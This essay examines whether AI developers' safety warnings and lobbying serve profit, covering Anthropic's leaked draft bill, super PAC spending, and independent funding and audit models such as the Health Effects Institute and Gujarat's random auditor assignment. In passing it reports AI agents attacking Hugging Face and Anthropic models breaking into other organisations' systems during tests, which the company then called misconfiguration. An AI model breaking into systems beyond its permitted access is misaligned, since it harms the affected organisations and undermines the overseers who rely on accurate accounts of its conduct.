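A company's gain from a rule doesn't show why the company supports it. We learn more from choices that sincere and self-interested supporters would make differently. For example, Baptists would also want the police to raid the bootleggers, and bootleggers would not. A developer that sincerely feared AI should accept rules that could stop its own models, and should keep giving warnings that cost it money. A developer that cared only about profit should back rules that hurt its rivals more than they hurt it, and resist enforcement against itself.

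Amodei offered evidence of this kind in a reply, reproduced by thezvi, to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, even through other countries, and Amodei says this has cost it significant business. It supports controls on chip exports although it depends on industry partners who disagree. It also helped pass California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular in Washington. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. The export controls do hold back Chinese competitors, but refusing customers is harder to explain by profit.

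One person can have both motives. An Anthropic employee who fears extinction and owns $5 million of the company's shares might support a strict law out of fear, yet be persuaded by arguments for a version that lets her employer keep selling its products.

Anthropic's strategy makes the profit and safety motives especially hard to separate. Amodei believes a careful company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so much more effectively if its models are among the best. On this view, almost anything that helps Anthropic compete also helps safety. He may be right, but if so, Anthropic's staff would have few chances to notice if profit had become the stronger motive.

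### Do warnings sell AI?

Warnings have not stopped people from buying AI. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei asked the industry to slow down. iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose about 47% from the previous quarter to $16.96 billion, while OpenAI's rose almost 50% to $10 billion. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners that OpenAI counts only in part.

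Anthropic's growth suggests that warnings don't sell AI. Its chief executive gives some of the loudest warnings, yet its growth slowed from 144% the quarter before, and OpenAI grew slightly faster. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had also cut prices and released new models. Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, but iXBT attributes the company's strength with business customers to its programming tools, which would explain the rise even if warnings contributed nothing.

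Warnings about a specific ability are closer to advertising than warnings about extinction are. In July Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A bank's head of security could read this as both a threat and a reason to buy the model. She can't tell from a statement that AI might kill everyone whether Claude is better than ChatGPT at finding flaws in her software.

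Public hostility is a major drawback to weigh against any extra sales from these warnings. In polling from the autumn of 2026 quoted by thezvi, 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Much of this anger concerns data centres and jobs, so we can't blame all of it on talk of extinction. But Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, interviewed in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), listed the companies' own statements that AI could "maybe kill us all" among the causes.

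Mowshowitz also argues that companies using danger as marketing would not discourage their staff from discussing it. This argument would be persuasive if the discouragement were well documented, but the evidence is mixed, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has spoken very openly about the danger. A company might also welcome general warnings from its chief executive while disliking an engineer's complaints about the company's own models.

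Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers could run a better test by collecting dozens of warnings that came without product news and checking whether the company's shares then rose relative to other technology shares. Until then, the claim that warnings are advertising is plausible for demonstrations of what a model can do but has little support as an explanation for warnings of extinction.

### Rules that only large companies can meet

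For the most part, the laws Anthropic has supported exempt the start-ups that Sacks was worried about. SB 53 covers only companies that run highly capable models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* explains. Anthropic's proposed federal law, the Advanced AI Framework, would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

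The rules could still be expensive for a growing competitor once it crossed the threshold. If compliance cost every covered company $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, while Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue ran at about $68 billion a year, would spend 0.07%. Real costs would probably rise with the number of models a company released, which would narrow the gap. Rules like these might partly protect the largest developers from medium-sized rivals, but they would not stop a small company from starting.

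Some of the developers' political money goes toward opposing stricter rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were using fear to get such rules. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

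OpenAI says it is not involved in the elections, and the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The legal distinction is real, but a legislator who angers Leading the Future could reasonably expect to have angered OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but Brockman later paid for a campaign against strict rules. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman has since told staff he doesn't plan to give the network another $25 million, and that he has called the matter "so much of a distraction".

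Anthropic funded the other side, but restricted how its money could be used. In February Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is linked to three super PACs. Journalists assumed that the money would pay for election advertisements. Anthropic corrected them only when Transformer's reporters, preparing *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, asked about a ban on political contributions by government contractors. The company then said it had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. In July it gave another $20 million, on terms that bar the group from using the money to influence elections for any office.

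The restriction still allowed some political influence. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked voters to urge him to support AI safeguards. The advertisement may not legally count as election spending because it did not tell voters how to vote. Individuals could also fund election spending directly. Amodei gave $1 million, by Sledge's account, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also donated.

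Neither network has been fully open about its donors. By the spring, Public First Action had passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it did not name, so outsiders cannot check whether those donors own shares in AI companies. Transformer contrasted this with Leading the Future, which it thought disclosed all of its donors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept later found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

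The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the election cycle, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races in November lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

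The companies also lobby in their own names. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for each. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI lobbied on subjects including safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for advanced models, and Anthropic on subjects including export controls and children's safety online. Such filings list the subjects but not the positions a company took, so they would not show whether a company that supported a safety rule in public had asked for a weaker one in private.

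### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to a few congressional offices. The table compares the bill with positions Anthropic had published when it made its two gifts. The bill's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

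| Subject | Published position | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking models | Government should be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people; a federal judge must agree |
| State laws | Congress should override them only if it enacts stronger safeguards | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
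| Outside evaluation | Developers should have to accept it | Required; developers may pay the evaluators, who must report imminent risks within 72 hours |

The draft would also have let only the Commerce Department, among federal agencies, ask a judge to suspend a model. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a critic quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), called the bill "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the full text, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

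Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, mainly because the proposal gave officials little power to write new rules or shut down a model in an emergency. But he pointed out that even someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had reason not to, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

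*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He also promised to revise the section on overriding state law. The promise suggests that criticism worked, but Anthropic made it only after the leak.

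Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking strict rules to burden small companies. The draft supports a different charge of capture. It would have covered large developers and made it hard for the government to stop their models, so every large developer would have benefited from its weak points. It would also have given Anthropic more duties than federal law then imposed. We might expect this draft from a company that wants regulation but also wants to limit what regulation can do to it.

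### The Stanford Review's account

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accuses the effective altruism movement, rather than one company, of planning the 2026 campaign for a slowdown. It reports that 1,300 employees of leading developers signed an open letter after the Hugging Face attack, and that two non-profits whose leaders or funders had ties to the movement helped with the letter. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His account had no followers, but within 15 minutes three accounts had shared the announcement, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Calvin.

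The timing is good evidence that Coxon and his supporters prepared the publicity, as campaigners generally do, but it doesn't show that they invented the danger or served a company. Much of the Review's other evidence is old forum accounts, former jobs and past relationships, which show that these people belong to the same community but don't establish that they were following a shared plan.

The Review is also wrong to describe Public First as primarily funded by Anthropic. By the end of June, Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million that Public First Action had raised, or at most a quarter, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The Review also notes that Anthropic is the largest contributor to the campaign of Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic had bought that bill, the bill should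 suit the company better than the one Anthropic drafted itself, but Bullock's comparison suggests that it suits the company less well.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The distraction claim has been tested most directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and asked how worried they were about various risks.

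Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes had called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to have been looking for a result that would please people who worry about them.

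The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. They can't show the effects of years of news coverage, or how warnings affect the way legislators and funders divide limited time and money. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but legislators have time for only so many hearings, and a dollar spent on alignment research can't also pay for a study of biased hiring software. Even then, warnings divert time or money from present harms only if it would otherwise have gone to them. Donors who came to AI through effective altruism might well have funded malaria nets or biosecurity instead.

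In Congress, alarm about future AI may even have helped people who want to restrain companies now. An observer quoted by thezvi reported that every senator at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026 seemed to want much stricter liability for developers. A stricter liability law could also help people whom AI products have already harmed, depending on how Congress wrote it. The report is one person's impression of one hearing, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

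Gebru and Whittaker have a better case about which harms AI rules cover. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could suspend a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not over discrimination or lost jobs. A company might prefer this because catastrophes are rare, whereas it could face complaints about discrimination every week. But other laws already deal with discrimination, and suspending a model would be an extreme remedy for it.

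Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win support for rules. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before the Hugging Face attack. By the pollster David Shor's measure, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

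### The opposite charge

Commercial interest could just as easily lead developers to understate the danger. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A mistake in setting up a test worries customers and regulators much less than a model with bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports were also mostly that the company was too confident that its models were safe.

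Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him, so Brendan Steinhauser of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he said, according to Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But Leading the Future's backers evidently thought strict rules would cost them more than they could earn from fear of AI.

A developer can overstate the danger of AI in general while understating the danger of its own products. A chief executive who calls for industry-wide rules may look responsible and lose few customers, because the warning applies to every competitor too. If he says the model his company released last month is unsafe, the company may lose sales, face lawsuits and have to withdraw the model. A company's warning about its own current model therefore deserves more weight than its reassurances about that model or its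 predictions about the industry.

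## Ways to fund and check research without giving the industry control

AI developers will probably keep paying for much of the research on their own products, since they have the money, the models and an interest in the results. They don't have to control that research. A company's control over a study or review depends on who pays, who chooses the project or the reviewer, who controls access to the evidence, and who controls publication. A company can pay for work without deciding anything else about it. Developers that let METR examine their models pay nothing for the work but still decide what METR sees.

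Other fields have tried to keep industry from controlling the research and audits it helps pay for. An institute that studies air pollution has done this well, while a trial of moderate drinking did it badly. An experiment in India measured what happens when companies can no longer choose their own auditors.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, founded in the United States in 1980, studies how vehicle emissions affect people's health. When it carried out its best-known project, about half of its funding came from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines, according to its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). An independent board ran the institute, with separate committees for research and for reviewing results.

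Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. An American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 adults found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities among those with data on fine particles. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency relied partly on these findings to set a new limit, and industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the raw data. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* recounts how Douglas Dockery, the Harvard study's first author, was met in Washington by people working for an industry-backed group, who wore white lab coats and carried signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality,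 so it asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis instead. The Cancer Society then offered its data too.

The institute's board appointed nine experts to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, and considered how close and recent other candidates' ties to the original researchers were. Critics of the research were eligible, and at least two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about it. The panel then advertised for a team to do the work, checked the strongest of the thirteen applicants for conflicts of interest, and chose a Canadian group led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Interested parties could comment on the plan but did not make the decisions. The institute took comments from the public and from an advisory board with members from the oil company Mobil, the United Auto Workers union and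 the Environmental Protection Agency.

Before Krewski's team started, a written agreement allowed it to use the original data in a secure facility and required it to return or dispose of them afterwards. The original researchers answered questions and could publish a response, but took no part in the analysis. A separate panel of scientists reviewed the results, and the institute published them without first sending the report to its corporate sponsors for review.

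Krewski's team put the gap in death rates at 28% in the Harvard data and 18% in the Cancer Society data, very close to the original figures. It then tested whether the link would disappear after accounting for dozens of other factors, such as exercise, income and the number of hospital beds in a city. The link persisted, though it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. It was stronger among people who had not finished high school.

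The industry that supplied half of the institute's money disliked this answer, so the arrangement can produce findings that its sponsors don't want, though we can't tell from one famous project how often it does. The reanalysis took more than three years from Harvard's request to the report, and the government had set its new limit long before then. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. The institute also had no power to demand the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society handed them over under heavy political pressure, which an AI developer may not face.

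### The alcohol trial

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also mixed public and company money, in a trial of whether a daily alcoholic drink protects the heart. BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018) describes the plan. About 7,800 people aged 50 or over, all at risk of heart disease, would have either one drink a day or none, and researchers would compare how many developed heart disease or diabetes. Five alcohol companies, including Heineken and Diageo, were to pay about two thirds of the $100 million cost through a foundation that collects private gifts for the NIH. The NIH institute that studies alcohol abuse sponsored the trial, so on paper a public body made the decisions.

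In practice, the separation had failed years before the first participant enrolled. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analysed e-mails from 2013 to 2015 that an NIH inquiry had made public. The researchers who wanted to run the trial had approached Diageo, and officials at the alcohol institute helped to win the industry over. In calls and meetings, sometimes over meals, company executives discussed the design with the researchers and officials, including the number of participants, the countries to include, how to present negative results and whether to count breast cancer as an outcome. One executive asked whether a narrower age range might be worthwhile. The files also described a study that would "show the J curve in all its glory", meaning that light drinkers would turn out healthier than people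 who don't drink.

The officials and researchers had their own reasons to want the trial. Scientific American reports that a 2015 e-mail between them suggested telling the industry that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe". The inquiry found that officials had steered the funding to their preferred lead researcher. It also reported reviewers' concerns that the trial was too small and too short to show much about cancer. The trial's main outcome measure left out heart failure. As a result, the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

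Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2018) reports that the NIH suspended the moderate drinking trial in May 2018, three months after enrolment began, with 105 participants. The NIH ended the trial in June. PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018) quotes the inquiry's doubts about whether the results would have been "actionable or believable". The researchers still defend the scientific integrity of their decisions.

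The alcohol companies had influence over the trial because they had not yet agreed to pay for it. A rule against interfering after a donation would have come too late, since the researchers had already shaped the trial to reassure donors. The Health Effects Institute also let companies comment on a research plan, but openly and alongside a union and a regulator, and a panel with no need to please them made the decisions. To prevent a repeat of the alcohol trial, a public body would have to settle the design and choose the researchers before it approached donors, or at least publish everything it told them. However, some donors won't pay for a study they can't vet. Officials admitted that the alcohol trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, and its question remains unanswered.

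### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under a system that began in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. Each team could audit at most 15 plants, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

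Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of collecting and testing the samples. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The team worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years.

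| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it agreed with the auditor | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

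Engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. *Unique study reduces pollution in India while calling conventional auditing markets into question* (2013) reports that the gap was even wider for particulates, as 59% of plants broke the limit but standard audits led to citations for only 7%.

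Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the experimenters' own research centre, reports that emissions fell by 28%, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. Comparing each firm with itself gave much the same result, with firms reporting more truthfully when the plant could not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This is strong evidence for treating a conflict of interest as a problem with someone's situation rather than her character.

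The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the team introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work.

The penalty for a false report also has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose an auditor would gain $10,000 from a false report, and a second reading would always expose it. With a 20% chance of a second reading, the auditor would expect to lose money by lying if exposure cost more than $50,000. If a second reading exposed only half of all false reports, exposure would have to cost more than $100,000.

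Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. Companies can therefore pay for their own audits without choosing the auditor.

AI would be harder to audit this way. Engineers in Gujarat measured pollution by a standard method, so a second reading could expose a false one, but two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Few organisations can review a leading AI developer, whereas Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment. Random assignment might also give a biology question to a team that knows little biology. Gujarat could close a plant that refused an audit or cut off its water and electricity, but the evaluators now working inside AI companies are mostly there by invitation.

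### Funds that AI developers support

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund pools money from several companies, as the Health Effects Institute does. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in October 2023 with private donors including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, who had both invested in Anthropic. Pooling keeps a researcher from depending on one company. But rival companies can still share an interest in avoiding strict rules and lawsuits, and unlike the institute, the fund doesn't get half its money from government to balance theirs.

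When the Forum launched the fund, it chose an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, to run it, with an advisory committee that included people from AI companies. Their presence is acceptable if they only comment, as Mobil's representative did at the Health Effects Institute, but not if they help decide which applicants get funding. A more serious weakness is that the fund is small and seems to be winding down. The Health Effects Institute has lasted more than 45 years, so its scientists could report an unwelcome result without expecting the institute to disappear. Researchers don't have that security if the sponsors can let a fund run down.

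The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives companies less control because a government body runs the selection. OpenAI supplies only about a fifth of the money, so the project could continue on a smaller scale if OpenAI left. OpenAI also joined an existing coalition, so it had less chance than the alcohol companies to bargain over the design before paying.

The institute could make OpenAI's promise not to influence the selection easier to check by publishing how it scored proposals and what it discussed with donors. But publication might deter some donors and make reviewers less frank. The institute would also still have a reason to avoid embarrassing developers, whoever pays for the research, because, like METR, it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models.

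Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation both back the Youth AI Safety Institute. Research on young people and chatbots could be costly for developers, as the lawsuits against Character.AI suggest. Good funding rules would not be enough to protect such research, because companies can also limit the data researchers get. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project in which Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about its teenage users but barred them from requesting the posts those teenagers had seen. Meta's own research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The four laboratories can't test that finding with the data they have, however independent they are.

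Researchers who study chatbots would similarly need to see conversations, with identifying details removed. Companies have good reasons to protect their users' privacy, but they could also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. An outside ethics board could decide what researchers see, instead of the company, which has a stake in the findings. But the board would add months to a project and might still refuse access to the most revealing material.

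### Public money and a right of access

Governments could pay for more research themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the $43.8 billion that Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million that the US government gave in grants on misinformation and disinformation over four years. Most of Meta's money goes into building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But even 1% of Meta's spending that year would be $438 million, well above the government's four-year total.

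Public money also has drawbacks. The US government has since cut or ended much of its support for research on misinformation, so a field that depends on one government can lose its funding after an election. Officials can also want a particular answer, as they did in the alcohol trial. A government that hopes its own AI companies will beat foreign rivals may be reluctant to fund evidence against them. Several public funders in different countries would be safer than one, though researchers would spend more time on applications.

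Public grants also don't give researchers access to company data. In the study of the 2020 US election, two academics chose their team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project. Meta also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". The researchers registered their plans in advance, which is meant to stop anyone from hiding or adjusting results. One of the papers disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. Some may have been sensible, but readers could not easily tell which.

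Bak-Coleman and colleagues want independent boards, rather than companies, to decide which researchers may use company data. Researchers would use the data in secure rooms like those used for US census records. The European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to create a legal right of access to data from online platforms, though it is too early to say how well it will work. Casper and colleagues think AI regulators should start with rules that help people find and study risks, because governments otherwise wait for evidence that companies have little reason to provide.

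A secure room would suit AI research too. Krewski's team worked on confidential medical data without releasing them, and evaluators could examine an unreleased model on a developer's own computers under similar rules. The risks are greater, however, because a stolen copy of a powerful model could help criminals or a rival company. Developers would reasonably insist on strict security checks, which would slow the work and exclude some capable researchers.

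Governments could also require companies to disclose which experiments they run, even if the results stay private, so that outsiders know what to ask about. But a company that had to disclose every study of possible harm might run fewer of them, especially if lawyers could use the list in court. Governments could reduce this risk by protecting companies from liability for having looked for a problem, but not for ignoring one they had found.

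### Audit laws

In 2026 lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813) took up outside audits of AI. A legal duty is stronger than a voluntary agreement because a developer can't cancel the audits after a harsh report. But if the developer still picks the auditor, the law has the same main weakness as Gujarat's old system.

Financial auditing has long had this problem, because companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Duflo and colleagues note that a 2002 US reform put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

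The version of AB 1405 that lawmakers debated in 2025 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. This could keep out some incompetent or dishonest auditors. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, and more than a quarter of their audits were still wrong in the factory's favour.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Developers could have chosen the most lenient of these organisations. The legal protection would have made a lenient certificate more valuable than an ordinary favourable review. The attorney general could have withdrawn the licence of an organisation that was too lenient, but would first have had to notice the leniency.

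Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill would require outside evaluation and allow developers to pay for it. Letting developers pay is less worrying than letting them choose the evaluator. If a regulator assigned the evaluator and fixed the fee, a developer could pay the full cost and still have no way to reward a favourable report. The small number of qualified organisations makes little difference. If a regulator drew at random from three, each would have a one-in-three chance of the next contract, whatever it had written in its last report.

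To stay independent, an auditor should also not own shares in the company, sell it other services or be negotiating for a job there. Disclosing such ties is not enough, since disclosure can make biased advice worse. The auditor should send its findings to the regulator and the company at the same time, so that nobody can soften them first. A second team should repeat part of some audits. Even if one in five audits were repeated in full, at $2 million per audit, the average cost would rise by $400,000, which a company with billions in revenue could easily afford.

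Delays and lost expertise would be bigger drawbacks than the fees. An auditor that knows a developer's systems can find problems a newcomer would miss, and a regulator that rotated auditors would lose some of that knowledge. It could preserve more by appointing each auditor for two or three years and then choosing the next one. A developer might also lose weeks of sales if it had to wait for an audit before every release. Yearly audits of the company's safety practices would avoid most of the wait, but they could miss a danger that appeared only in the newest model.

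A regulator could deal with gaps in expertise by grouping auditors by subject and drawing at random within each group. Developers could object to an auditor with close ties to a competitor, as long as the regulator decided whether the objection was fair. If some subjects had too few qualified auditors, the regulator might have to train its own staff or fund new auditing organisations. That would take years, and the new organisations would recruit from a field in which many experts have worked for developers or hope to.

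### The arrangements compared

The last row of the table describes an AI audit based on the Gujarat model. The experiment supports this design, but using it would require a new law.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the project or reviewer | Who controls access | Who controls publication | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own research | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | No independent check |
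| AI Safety Fund | Developers and private donors | The fund's managers, with advice partly from company staff | Developers, for anything not public | Grantees, within the terms of their grants | Small, and sponsors can let it lapse |
| Alignment Project | The UK government, OpenAI and other partners | The UK's AI Security Institute | Developers, for unreleased models | Grantees, within the terms of their grants | The institute needs developers' cooperation |
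| Purely public grants | Taxpayers | A government agency | Developers, for unreleased models | Grantees, within the terms of their grants | Less money, exposed to political change |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | METR, though Anthropic can redact | Anthropic can end it |
| Audit on the Gujarat model | The developer, at a fixed fee | A regulator, by random draw | The law | The auditor and the regulator | Delay, and a poorer match of expertise |
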